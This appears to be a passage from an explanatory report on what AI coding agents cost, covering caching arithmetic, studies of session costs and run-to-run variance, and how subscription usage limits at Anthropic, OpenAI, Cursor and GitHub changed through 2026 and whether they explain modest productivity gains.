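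These cost estimates are for Opus 5.5 and assume that 500 of the 5,000 tokens added at each step are the model's output. Without caching, the ten-step run would cost $2.60 and the hundred-step run $116. With caching, tokens cost $5 per million to store once and $0.20 per million each time they are reread. The hundred-step run then costs $2.68 for 535,000 cache writes, $5.64 for 28.2 million cache reads and $1.00 for 50,000 output tokens, or $9.32 in all. The ten-step run costs $0.63. The hundred-step run therefore costs about 15 times as much as the ten-step run with caching, compared with about 45 times as much without it.

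Caching lowers the price of the tokens an agent rereads but not their number, so multiplying its total tokens by the list price of input gives far too high a cost. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) recalculated the cost of 600 published agent runs and found that ignoring the cache overstated it by a factor of about seven on average. This assumes that cache reads cost a tenth of the input price and that the cache worked almost perfectly.

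The percentage difference in cost between a more expensive model and a cheaper one also shrinks on a long job. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for fresh input and output, but the same for cache reads. If both models took the same steps, the ten-step run would cost 83% more on Fable 5.2 and the hundred-step run 39% more.

### What real sessions cost

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers' everyday work between September 2025 and June 2026. The cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens. Although cached tokens are billed at a lower rate, rereading the context made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices. New input, including cache writes, made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

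The median session cost $0.61 and the average $9.70, while the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more each. A few very long sessions raise the average, as expected from the formula. The developers used the agents mainly to build and study research software, so their sessions may not resemble those at a typical company.

In these sessions, steps that increased the context added about 1,800 tokens on average, less than in the invented example. At that rate and with the same starting context, ten times as many steps results in about 27 times as many tokens read.

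The costs of shorter jobs break down differently. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) analysed Claude Code runs that averaged about 117,000 tokens of cache reads per run, fewer than the median Claude step in *TraceLab* reads. Cache writes made up 44.3% of the cost of these runs and cache reads 35.4%. This fits the formula, because the tokens written grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the tokens reread grow with the square of that number.

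*GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on programming the rules of video games, gives an example from mid-2026 models. Anthropic's Opus 5, running in Claude Code, averaged 52.5 turns and read 5.4 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, running in Codex, averaged 9.3 turns and read about 0.55 million. Opus took 5.6 times as many turns and read about ten times as many tokens, but the two differ in much besides the number of turns, so this is only an illustration. At list prices, with five-minute caching, each Opus 5 task would cost about $6.

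### Summaries, fresh starts and lunch breaks

If rereading is the problem, one remedy is to give the agent less to reread. The table compares the single hundred-step run with two ways of doing this, at Opus 5.5's prices.

| Way of doing the job | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 steps | 28.75 million | $116.00 | $9.32 |
| The same, with a summary after step 50 | 17.04 million | $69.36 | $7.42 |
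| Ten separate sessions of ten steps | 6.25 million | $26.00 | $6.33 |

In the second row, the model summarizes the first 50 steps in 10,000 tokens, and the agent continues with a context of 50,000 tokens. This cuts the number of tokens read by 41% but the cost by only 20%, because the model has to reread the whole history to write the summary and the server has to store the new, shorter context.

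Using ten fresh sessions saves about a third of the money if each one can start work immediately. But a new session often has to find and reread files from the previous one. If each of the nine later sessions needs five extra steps for this, the job costs $8.76 and most of the saving disappears. Starting afresh therefore suits unrelated tasks best. Anthropic recommends clearing the context between tasks, and summarising it after finishing part of a task.

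Deleting old material from the middle of the context can cost more than it saves. The cache only works for an unbroken match from the start of the prompt, so the server has to reprocess everything after the deletion. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, express the trade-off as a rule. Deleting *d* tokens that have *f* tokens after them pays off when

*r* × *c* × *d* > (1 − *c*) × *f*

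where *r* is the number of requests still to come and *c* is the price of a cache read divided by the price of fresh input. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 tokens of old test output with 5,000 tokens after it. If cache reads cost a tenth of fresh input, the deletion pays only when more than 45 requests remain. On Opus 5.5, where they cost a twentieth, it takes more than 95. The cheaper cache reads become, the less sense it makes to trim.

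Yang and colleagues tested whether shortening the prompt lowers costs in more than 20,000 runs of open models on software tasks. One common method hides all but the ten latest tool results. It would have saved 19% and 25% on the two main models if cache reads cost the same as fresh input. With cache reads at a tenth of the price of fresh input, it raised the cost by 116% and 87%. The share of tasks solved barely changed. Some agents also took more steps when they lost information, so a shorter prompt did not always make a run cheaper.

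Claude Code's cache also expires, after an hour on a subscription and by default after five minutes when the developer pays by the token. If a developer paying by the token goes to lunch just before step 80 of the long run, the server has to process all 435,000 tokens again. That step then costs about $2.19 instead of $0.12, which adds more than a fifth to the bill for the whole job. Switching models mid-session also makes the server process everything again, because each model has its own cache. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses made servers process 3.8 times the number of new tokens.

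### The same task can cost twice as much the next day

The formula gives the cost of a run from its number of steps, but nobody knows that number in advance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how unpredictable it is by running eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. Each model tried every task four times, using the same open-source agent.

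These tasks used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat or single-turn puzzles about code. The difference in cost is smaller, because most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads at a low price, while chat has a higher proportion of output, which costs more.

The most expensive of a model's four runs at a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the most extreme case one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The number of turns can also vary widely between runs. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports a task that took anywhere from 7 to 18 turns with identical settings. Going from 7 turns to 18 would nearly quadruple the number of tokens read by the invented agent, given its starting context and growth. Kumar and Pandey found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation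 in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result explained 4%.

More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs at a task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. An unusually expensive run may therefore be stuck, and it is worth checking before paying for more steps. However, an agent that fails early on will often keep trying, which uses more tokens, so these results don't show that using fewer tokens makes an agent more accurate.

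Across models, however, higher token use generally went with more solved tasks, though there were large exceptions. GPT-5 solved many tasks with few tokens. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, used the most tokens and solved the fewest tasks.

Developers can only roughly predict how many tokens a task will use from how hard it seems. Experts estimated how long each of the 500 tasks would take a person. About 7% of the tasks they put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they put at over an hour, and 11% of the tasks they put at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task they put at under 15 minutes.

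Bai and colleagues also had each model inspect the code and forecast its own token use before starting. The correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model's forecasts were too low. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much. Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, called the difficulty of forecasting the main obstacle to charging for agents by result (Smith, 2026, *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*).

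This study tested 2025 models on single bug fixes, and newer models may forecast better. Other methods may also forecast better than asking the agent. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used a cheap probe to predict the cost of a new task, and found that careful instructions could substantially cut token use on some tasks.

Large repetitive jobs should be easier to budget for. If a migration consists of 1,000 similar files, the cheap and expensive runs largely average out, so a team can run an agent on 50 of them and multiply the cost by 20. A team can't estimate the cost of a single large feature this way because it will build the feature only once.

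### Why a bill can rise when list prices do not

Reasoning is one cause, because reasoning tokens count as output. Anthropic says Claude Code's default reasoning allowance can reach tens of thousands of tokens per request, depending on the model. If a newer model used 2,000 more reasoning tokens at each step of the hundred-step run, the run would cost $4.00 (43%) more, even if the harness dropped the reasoning from later prompts. Developers can lower the effort setting for simple work.

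Running several agents at once also uses more tokens, because each agent builds up and rereads its own context. Anthropic estimates that a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents plan their work before editing. However, a helper agent can save tokens, for example by reading a long log and returning only a short answer, which keeps the log out of the main agent's context.

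The third cause is that vendors sometimes change the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Anthropic introduced a new one with Opus 4.7 that may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. *TraceLab* lists the same price per token for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, so a team that gave the new model the same files and got back the same answers could have paid up to 35% more. A company that tracks tokens per pull request cannot compare counts from before and after a tokenizer change.

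Bills can also fall while headline prices stay the same. In September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. One developer priced ten days of Claude Code records at list rates, and cache reads came to 67% of the cost on Fable 5 (paddo, 2026, *Two Meters*). The cut would have halved that bill if the developer's use had stayed the same. But use often changes with the model. At JetBrains, the same number of commits took more tokens on a newly released model.

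### What a typical developer spends

Anthropic publishes averages for companies that use Claude Code. The figures below come from the July 2025 and 4 December 2026 versions of its cost page.

| | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per developer per day | $6 | about $13 |
| 90% of users stay below, per day | $12 | $30 |
| Average per developer per month | $50–60 | $150–250 |

The December figures also appear in the August version, so they predate Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which have cheaper cache reads. The 2026 average counts only days when a developer used Claude Code, while the 2025 version just gives a figure per day, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

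Daily spending roughly doubled between the two versions, while monthly spending rose between 2.5 and 5 times, so developers were probably also using Claude Code on more days. At $13 a day, the 2026 monthly range corresponds to about 12 to 19 days of use.

Independent data from Jellyfish show a mean of $248 a month in May 2026, at the top of Anthropic's range, although they cover a different set of companies. The company that set out to double its pull requests had no limit on tokens and spent $856 per developer in April, more than three times the top of the range. A developer who ran the hundred-step job on Opus 5.5 three times in a day would spend about $28, still under the threshold that 90% of users stay below.

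## How do subscription plans and their usage limits work?

A developer who ran that hundred-step job three times every working day would use about $590 worth of tokens a month at list prices. Most subscriptions cost $200 a month or less, so vendors limit how much work subscribers can do for that fee. Of the four leading products, only GitHub Copilot has a limit stated in dollars.

### The plans in December 2026

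The table covers plans for individuals. API prices are the per-token rates that a vendor charges developers who pay by usage.

| | Claude | Codex | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | Pro from $17, Max $100, Ultra $200 | Plus $20 (as of May), Pro $100, $200 or $500 | Plus $8, Premium $30, Super $100, Ultra $200 | Pro $10, Pro+ $39, Max $100 |
| What uses up the allowance | Work in Claude's apps and Claude Code; more for longer jobs and dearer models | Work in Codex and ChatGPT Work; more for longer jobs, dearer models and faster modes | Cursor's own models, in Cursor and the Grok apps | Tokens, at each model's price; autocomplete is free |
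| Reset | Weekly, and every five hours on Pro and Max | Weekly, and every five hours on Plus | Weekly | First day of the month |
| Options at the limit | Wait, upgrade or buy credits | Wait, upgrade, buy credits or use a reset | Wait, upgrade or use prepaid credit | Wait, upgrade or set a budget for extra use |
| What the vendor leaves out | Size of the allowance | Size of the weekly allowance | Size of the weekly pool | How long the variable part of the allowance will last |

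Claude's Pro and Max plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit that run at the same time. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, Max includes five times Pro's usage in both periods, and the weekly limit resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. The page doesn't give either plan's limits in tokens, messages or hours, and Anthropic reserves the right to add other caps. Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on the expensive Fable models, after which they have to switch to another Claude model or pay for credits.

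Ultra includes ten times Pro's weekly usage and has no five-hour limit for verified accounts, according to Anthropic's help pages as reported in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026). Max and Ultra therefore both cost $20 a month for each Pro-sized weekly allowance, so heavy users get no discount for buying more. Ultra also lets verified subscribers use a week's allowance in long bursts.

According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers who have turned on usage credits can keep working past their plan's limit at API prices until they reach a monthly spending cap they set themselves. Anthropic doesn't normally refund credits, and those bought on or after 7 December 2026 generally expire after 12 months.

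On Codex, a five-hour window starts with the subscriber's first message after the previous window ends. OpenAI estimates that a Plus subscriber can send 5 to 45 messages per window to GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it lists, or 350 to 3,000 to the small GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because the work per message varies, from correcting a spelling mistake to building a new feature. The Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit, but they do have a weekly allowance. Fast mode uses it up 2.5 times as fast, and Ultrafast mode, which only the $500 plan includes, uses it up eight times as fast.

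Some Codex subscribers have saved resets from promotions, which they can use to refill their allowance when they choose. Eligible Plus and Pro subscribers can also buy a reset that takes effect immediately. Switching to a smaller model does not restore a shared allowance that has run out. A task uses the allowance even if Codex makes a mistake or fails to finish.

Cursor now comes in a joint subscription with X and Grok, which SpaceX also owns. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* describes one weekly usage pool that covers only the company's own models. A subscriber who wants Claude or GPT models inside Cursor needs at least the $30 plan and pays API prices from the first request. Ultra costs 25 times as much as Plus and includes 50 times the usage, but Cursor doesn't publish the size of the Plus pool. Unused allowance does not carry over. Customers on older plans keep them, with two monthly pools,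 one of which covers other companies' models.

Copilot's allowance is the easiest to check. GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals* sets one credit at one cent and gives each plan two sets of credits. The base credits are worth the same as the subscription price, and GitHub says they will never change. The "flex allotment" adds more credits, and GitHub may change it as the cost of models changes.

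| Copilot plan | Base credits | Flex allotment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $10 | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| Pro+, $39 | $39 | $31 | $70 |
| Max, $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 |

At Opus 5.5's list prices, Copilot Pro's $15 would pay for the hundred-step job once a month, and Copilot Max's $200 would pay for it 21 times. The published plan rules for Claude, Codex and Cursor don't allow the same calculation.

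### From counting requests to counting tokens

Until mid-2025, Cursor's main plan included 500 requests a month, and subscribers who used them up could pay for more or continue with slower responses, according to Cursor's *Plans & Usage*. Like Copilot's plans before June 2026, it limited requests rather than tokens, which made it generous to people who gave it long jobs.

In summer 2025 Cursor switched from limiting the number of requests to limiting the dollar value of usage. Its price page later listed $20 of usage at API prices in the Pro plan, $70 in Pro Plus and $400 in Ultra, plus an unspecified bonus. An agent session that counted as one request and used $2 of tokens would have taken a five-hundredth of the monthly allowance under the old rule, but a tenth of Pro's guaranteed usage under the new one.

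Cursor's $200-a-month Ultra plan, launched in June 2025, included usage worth twice its price. Zeff (2025) reported in *Anysphere launches a $200-a-month Cursor AI coding subscription* that Cursor's head, Michael Truell, said multi-year deals with the model makers made the plan possible, so Cursor probably paid less than the list price for those tokens.

### Anthropic's weekly limits

Anthropic tried to discourage constant use before it set a weekly cap. Under its April 2025 rules, the $100 Max plan included at least 225 short messages per five hours, and the $200 plan at least 900. Anthropic also warned that it might restrict anyone who exceeded 50 five-hour sessions a month, which is up to 250 hours.

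On 28 July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, starting in late August. It estimated that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people were running Claude Code around the clock, and that one had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The 5% was a forecast based on usage in July 2025, not a count of subscribers who have since reached a limit. Average daily spending on Claude Code at Anthropic's business customers has roughly doubled since then. The 5% was also a share of all subscribers, including people who only chat. If a quarter of subscribers used Claude Code and only they were affected, the limits would have affected 20% of Claude Code users.

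Anthropic also said that most people on the $200 plan could expect roughly 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, the cheaper model, and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4, the stronger one. A week has 168 hours, so only people running several agents at once could reach the Sonnet limit. A developer who relied on Opus could reach the 24-hour figure in a normal working week.

The plans' names were misleading about the weekly limits. Anthropic called the $100 plan Max 5x and the $200 plan Max 20x, which looks like a fourfold difference, but the weekly estimate for Sonnet was 140 to 280 hours on the $100 plan and only about 1.7 times as much on the $200 plan. The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, which is how Anthropic's December 2025 rules defined them. In October 2026 Anthropic renamed the plans Max and Ultra.

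### The changes of spring and summer 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was short of computing capacity. In March it doubled usage limits for two weeks outside a six-hour peak period on weekdays, without counting the extra usage towards weekly limits. The AI Economy's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026) reported that later that month Anthropic said subscribers would use up their five-hour limits faster at peak hours because of growing demand. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described tighter limits and periodic outages in April.

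In May, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max. On the same day, its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Anthropic doubled the size of a session but did not raise the weekly limits in that announcement, so subscribers did not get twice as much Claude Code overall. Suppose a subscriber's weekly allowance had been worth ten full sessions. After the change, the subscriber could do twice as much in each session, but the allowance would run out after five. The change helped people who work in bursts but gave no extra usage to those who already used their whole weekly allowance.

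Anthropic raised the weekly limits by 50% on 13 May, but only for Claude Code. Its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* described the increase as a limited-time offer, after which limits would return to their standard levels. The technology news site Notebookcheck reported that Anthropic extended the offer four times over the summer. On 14 September, Anthropic ended the offer and permanently raised the standard weekly limits by 25%.

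Over the summer the allowance was 50% above its level before 13 May, and since the change in September it has been 25% above that level. The September change was therefore a 17% cut from the week before. Anthropic had published the end date of the summer allowance in advance, but after four extensions many subscribers had probably planned their work around the higher amount.

### Copilot's switch in June

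On 1 June 2026, GitHub replaced its flat price per request with credits. It also stopped letting subscribers continue on a cheaper model after they had used up the month's requests, so work now stops unless the subscriber or employer has agreed to pay for more. Subscribers who had paid for a year kept their requests until their plan expired, but GitHub raised the number of requests that each use of a model counts as.

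GitHub first announced only credits equal to the fee, then added the flex allotment before the switch took effect. In June, July and August, business customers received $30 of credits per person for the usual $19, after which the allowance was due to fall to $19. Their employees could also share one pool, so heavy users could use credits that light users left over.

### OpenAI removes a limit, then brings it back

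OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit on Codex for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and restored it for Plus subscribers on 25 August. In *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*, Mendes quotes two reasons from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering for Codex and ChatGPT. The limit spreads the load on OpenAI's computers, which lets the company keep weekly allowances generous. Newer users had also been accidentally using up a week's allowance and not understanding why Codex had stopped.

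On 29 September OpenAI told $200 Pro subscribers by email that it would reduce their allowance. At the end of October it cancelled the reduction and announced larger allowances instead. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, allowances doubled on the $100 and $500 plans, but on the $200 plan only subscribers with the lower of two existing allowances got more. The rest kept the allowance they had. However, 凤凰网's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reported that OpenAI had doubled usage on all three Pro plans.

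A day later Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts. Prices and weekly allowances did not change, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

### Why a fixed fee needs a limit

Suppose a vendor sells a $200 plan without usage limits to 100 people. Ninety-five of them use it lightly and cost the vendor $50 each in computing. The other five run agents day and night and cost $5,000 each.

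| | No limit | Heavy users capped at $1,000 of cost | Heavy users leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $20,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 |
| Cost of 95 light users | $4,750 | $4,750 | $4,750 |
| Cost of five heavy users | $25,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Result | -$9,750 | +$10,250 | +$14,250 |

The cap turns a loss of $9,750 into a surplus of $10,250 without affecting 95% of the customers. Even with the cap, each heavy user costs the vendor $800 more than they pay, so the vendor would earn more if heavy users left. The vendor may want to keep them anyway, because they tend to be the people colleagues ask about which tool to buy.

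If the vendor raised the price for everyone instead of limiting usage, it would need to charge $297.50 to break even. Some light users would refuse to pay that for $50 worth of computing. If 40 of them left, the remaining 60 customers would cost $27,750 to serve, so the break-even price would rise to $462.50 and more light users would leave.

The numbers are invented, but real use is about as uneven. In Jellyfish's data, the top 1% of developers spend more than 20 times as much on tokens as the typical developer. Jellyfish values tokens at list prices, which are probably higher than a vendor's own cost. Anthropic's own cost was probably also lower than its "tens of thousands" figure, if the company valued that usage at its list prices.

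A weekly or monthly cap limits the total cost of serving a customer, while a five-hour cap limits peak demand. Suppose 1,000 subscribers may each use 100 units of computing a week. If they all used their full allowance on Monday morning, the vendor would need hardware for 100,000 units in one five-hour period, and that hardware would sit idle until the following Monday. A cap of 20 units per five hours would cut the peak to 20,000 units without changing the weekly allowance.

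### Capacity, abuse, margin or upselling?

Vendors and commentators give four explanations for limits, and each fits some of the rules better than others.

The timing of the changes suggests that computing capacity was scarce. Anthropic gave users free extra usage during off-peak hours, tightened limits during peak hours, and relaxed them when it gained a data centre. Sottiaux also cited scarce capacity as the reason for the five-hour limit on Codex. GitHub restricted Copilot's individual plans and paused new self-service business purchases in spring 2026, and described both as measures for reliability and performance.

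But a subscriber who reaches a Claude or Codex limit can usually buy credits and continue within seconds, which requires the vendor to have spare capacity at that moment. OpenAI has also sold companies Codex-only seats that have no rate limits and are billed by the token, though it stopped offering new ones on its Business plans in June 2026. Charging for extra use does reduce demand, since many people will wait instead of paying, but these offers suggest that the limits depend at least as much on who pays for the computing as on how much is available.

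Vendors also limit usage to protect their margins. GitHub said it had been absorbing the cost of long sessions, and Anthropic said in 2025 that a few users were "very costly to support". Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that vendors still partly subsidise AI use and that investors will not tolerate this for long. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second. That spending includes training new models, so the ratio doesn't show whether subscriptions lose money.

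Capacity and margin are also hard to separate. Anthropic attributed most of the fall in that ratio to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. A vendor that runs short of computing capacity can rent more at a high price, which lowers its margin.

Account sharing and resale are a smaller part of the reason for usage limits. Ten people who share one $200 account can keep it busy all day and pay $20 each. OpenAI bans sharing passwords and reselling access, and Cursor authorises no resellers. On its Ultra plan, Anthropic checks accounts and payment records for signs of fraud and abuse, and removes the five-hour limit from accounts that pass. Abuse may therefore be a reason for the five-hour limit on new accounts, but the weekly limit applies even to accounts that pass the checks.

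The fourth explanation is that limits push people towards more expensive plans. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the cheaper plans have the five-hour limit and the most expensive ones don't. If the limit were only meant to smooth the load, vendors would want it most on the plans with the largest allowances. 凤凰网 quotes a joke on X that the only cure for the five-hour limit was to buy the $200 plan. Cheaper plans do have many more subscribers, and Sottiaux's point about new users who accidentally use up a week's allowance is a fair reason to keep the limit on Plus. But that point doesn't explain why Anthropic keeps the limit on the $100 Max plan, whose subscribers are hardly beginners.

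Competition also leads vendors to change their limits, sometimes within a day, as in late October. The cost of serving a few very heavy users best explains why weekly and monthly caps exist, and computing capacity best explains when vendors tighten or loosen them. Sales strategy probably influences which customers get relief first.

### Complaints about limits that users can't see

Subscribers complain about the size of the limits and about not being able to tell what uses them up. When Cursor changed its prices in June 2025, one customer wrote in a thread on its forum, *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, that the company had removed the request count from the dashboard. The customer had relied on that count to know when to add money and what the money bought. According to Cursor's documentation, the dashboard now shows the cost of each request.

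Some Codex users have reported that their allowance fell while they weren't working. In *Pro plan*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one person reported having 57% of the weekly allowance left at the end of a day and 33% the next morning. Such posts can't establish a fault, because an agent left running overnight would have the same effect, and people without problems rarely post.

OpenAI's help pages differ on whether Support can investigate when a subscriber reaches a limit sooner than expected. On one page, OpenAI writes that Support cannot do this for personal plans. On another, about the Pro plans, it writes that Support can investigate if OpenAI counted usage incorrectly. A subscriber would have to know that there was a counting error before asking. OpenAI says it checks for errors in its counting, and subscribers can see which models and recent chats accounted for the most usage.

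Providers can change a plan's limits after customers have paid, which causes a different kind of complaint. One Cursor customer had prepaid $1,920 for a year of the old Ultra plan before SpaceX took over. The customer objected in *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid* that people with a more expensive X subscription were getting the same plan at no extra charge. Support replied that Ultra subscribers now had Grok Bot as well, which the customer called "a slap in the face".

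Vendors defend vague limits mainly by saying that no message count would be accurate, because one message can use hundreds of times as many tokens as another. That is true, and OpenAI's range of 5 to 45 messages is of little help in planning a week. But vendors could still publish the allowance in tokens or dollars, as GitHub does and as Cursor did in 2025. OpenAI already publishes exact rates in credits per million tokens for business customers who pay by use, and estimates that Codex costs them an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month.

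A vague limit lets the vendor change the allowance without changing the plan's stated terms. Anthropic defines Max as five times Pro, so if it cut Pro's allowance by a fifth, Max's would also shrink by a fifth and the definition would still hold. Nothing here suggests that Anthropic has done this secretly, and it announced each of the 2026 changes described above. But subscribers could detect an unannounced cut only by tracking their own token use from week to week.

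The rules for automated use are the least settled. Developers can start Claude Code from a script, so a single subscription can run all night with no one at the keyboard. Anthropic announced a change to how this use counts, then paused it on 15 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Scripts run under a subscription still count toward its ordinary limits. Since October, the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits, which developers can use for these scripts without drawing on their weekly allowance.

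## Do usage limits explain the gap between expected and actual gains?

A usage limit rarely interrupts a quick bug fix, but it can stop a large task halfway. A developer who expected an agent to finish a feature by evening will naturally blame the limit after being locked out for half the day. Limits can explain the gap across developers only if many of them reach the limits, lose a lot when they do, and would otherwise have gained what they expected.

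### How a limit stretches a large task

Suppose a job needs four five-hour allowances and the agent spends each one in two hours. The agent has to run for only eight hours. But a new allowance starts only when the previous five hours are up, so a developer who begins at 9:00 has this schedule:

| Allowance | Agent works | Next allowance available |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9:00–11:00 | 14:00 |
| Second | 14:00–16:00 | 19:00 |
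| Third | 19:00–21:00 | midnight |
| Fourth | midnight–2:00 | |

The agent takes 17 hours to complete eight hours of running time, and somebody has to restart it in the evening and again at midnight. If the developer goes home at 17:00 instead, the third allowance goes unused until the next morning, and the job finishes at 16:00 on the second day, 31 hours after it began.

In general, let *n* be the number of allowances a job needs, *W* the length of each period in hours and *r* the hours the agent takes to use up one allowance. Then:

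elapsed time = (*n* − 1) × *W* + *r*

A job that fits into one allowance finishes in two hours with no delay. A job that needs four allowances takes roughly twice as long as it would without the limit, and a very long job takes almost *W* / *r* times as long, which is 2.5 here. So a limit that most developers never notice can slow large tasks a great deal. A weekly limit can cause longer delays. If the week's allowance ran out after the third session, the last two hours of the four-allowance job would have to wait for the weekly reset, possibly for days.

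A usage limit can delay a job without taking up much more of the developer's working time. Suppose a job would take 40 hours by hand and 8 hours with an assistant, a speedup of 5. If a limit adds 9 hours of waiting and the developer does nothing useful in that time, the job takes 17 hours and the speedup falls to about 2.4. If the developer does other useful work during the wait, the limit wastes almost none of their time, and the only loss is to the people waiting for the feature, who get it later.

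A usage limit can reduce the gain from an AI assistant but can hardly turn it into a loss, because a developer who reaches the limit can continue by hand. METR's finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI therefore needs a different explanation. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, none of which was a usage limit.

Waiting has other drawbacks. After a three-hour wait, Claude Code's cache has expired, so it has to process the whole context again, which probably uses up some of the new allowance. The developer also has to remember what the agent was doing. Some people avoid the wait by switching to a smaller model, and then spend time correcting its mistakes.

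Developers can also pay to continue. If the credits to finish a job cost $60 and the developer's time costs the employer $100 an hour, paying is cheaper than waiting once the wait would waste more than 36 minutes of that time. Developers can also subscribe to a second vendor. In the example, a developer with two equal plans could use the first from 9:00 to 11:00 and the second from 11:00 to 13:00, then return to the first at 14:00 and the second at 16:00. The job would finish at 18:00, nine hours after it began. The real saving would be smaller, because the second agent also has to read the project.

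Two plans can allow heavy use. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reported using about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on plans that cost $100 each.

### Do most developers reach a limit, and do those without one gain more?

If usage limits caused the gap, most developers should reach them, developers without limits should get the gains they expected, and output should fall when developers lose access.

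Most developers probably don't reach their usage limits. Anthropic expected its weekly limits to affect less than 5% of subscribers, and more than half of the developers in Jellyfish's data used less than $100 worth of tokens a month. This evidence is indirect, because no vendor has published a count of people who reached a limit.

The effect of usage limits on the average gain depends heavily on the share of developers who reach them. Suppose developers gain 25% with limits, and those who reach a limit would gain 100% without it. If 5% of developers reach one, removing it would raise the average gain from 25% to about 29%. If 20% reach one, the average would rise to 40%, which is still far from doubling output.

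Limits might also affect people who never reach them. A developer who can't see how large an allowance is may avoid giving the agent a big job for fear of running out halfway. Vendors would then record few people at the limit, even though it was holding back the work that might gain most. Data from the company that set out to double its pull requests are some evidence against this. It did not limit tokens, yet its median pull request grew to only 61 changed lines, so the typical developer did not hand over huge jobs even without a limit.

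Developers' complaints don't show clearly how much usage limits matter. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examined issue reports from the community around Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Most of the problems concerned running the assistants, including failed execution, logins, quotas and billing. Only 2.4% of the 169 reports in the final sample were about hallucination, meaning false or invented output. Quotas cause some of the trouble, but the published categories don't separate them from other faults. People go to an issue tracker to report malfunctions, so it is a poor place to look for complaints about bad code.

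Developers without tight limits have gained less than the enthusiasts expected. The company with no token limit gained about 46%, against a target of 100%. The Microsoft engineers whom Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, before Microsoft introduced spending limits in August 2026, gained 24%. American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* reported that the American bank, which later tried to rein in AI spending, estimated a productivity gain of 5% to 15% for regular Copilot users.

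These comparisons make it hard to argue that the vendors' caps are the main reason ordinary developers don't double their output. Most of the best evidence on gains also comes from large employers, whose staff don't use the plans with five-hour windows. Willison noted that the subsidised individual plans are no longer available to companies of Uber's size. Limits could still reduce gains, because a company that lifts them may run into another obstacle, such as slow review, and its developers would gain more if it removed both.

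### What happened when people lost access

The most direct evidence comes from events in which many people lost access to a tool at once. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used a US export control directive that made Anthropic's Fable 5 model unavailable for 19 days in June 2026 as a natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the first few days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT in April 2023, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer period of the ban. All three papers compared affected developers on GitHub with similar developers who had not lost access.

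| | Hua | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool lost | Fable 5, for 19 days | ChatGPT, first four working days of the ban | ChatGPT, for four weeks |
| Still available | Opus 4.8 and other models | GitHub Copilot, other chatbots | GitHub Copilot, other chatbots |
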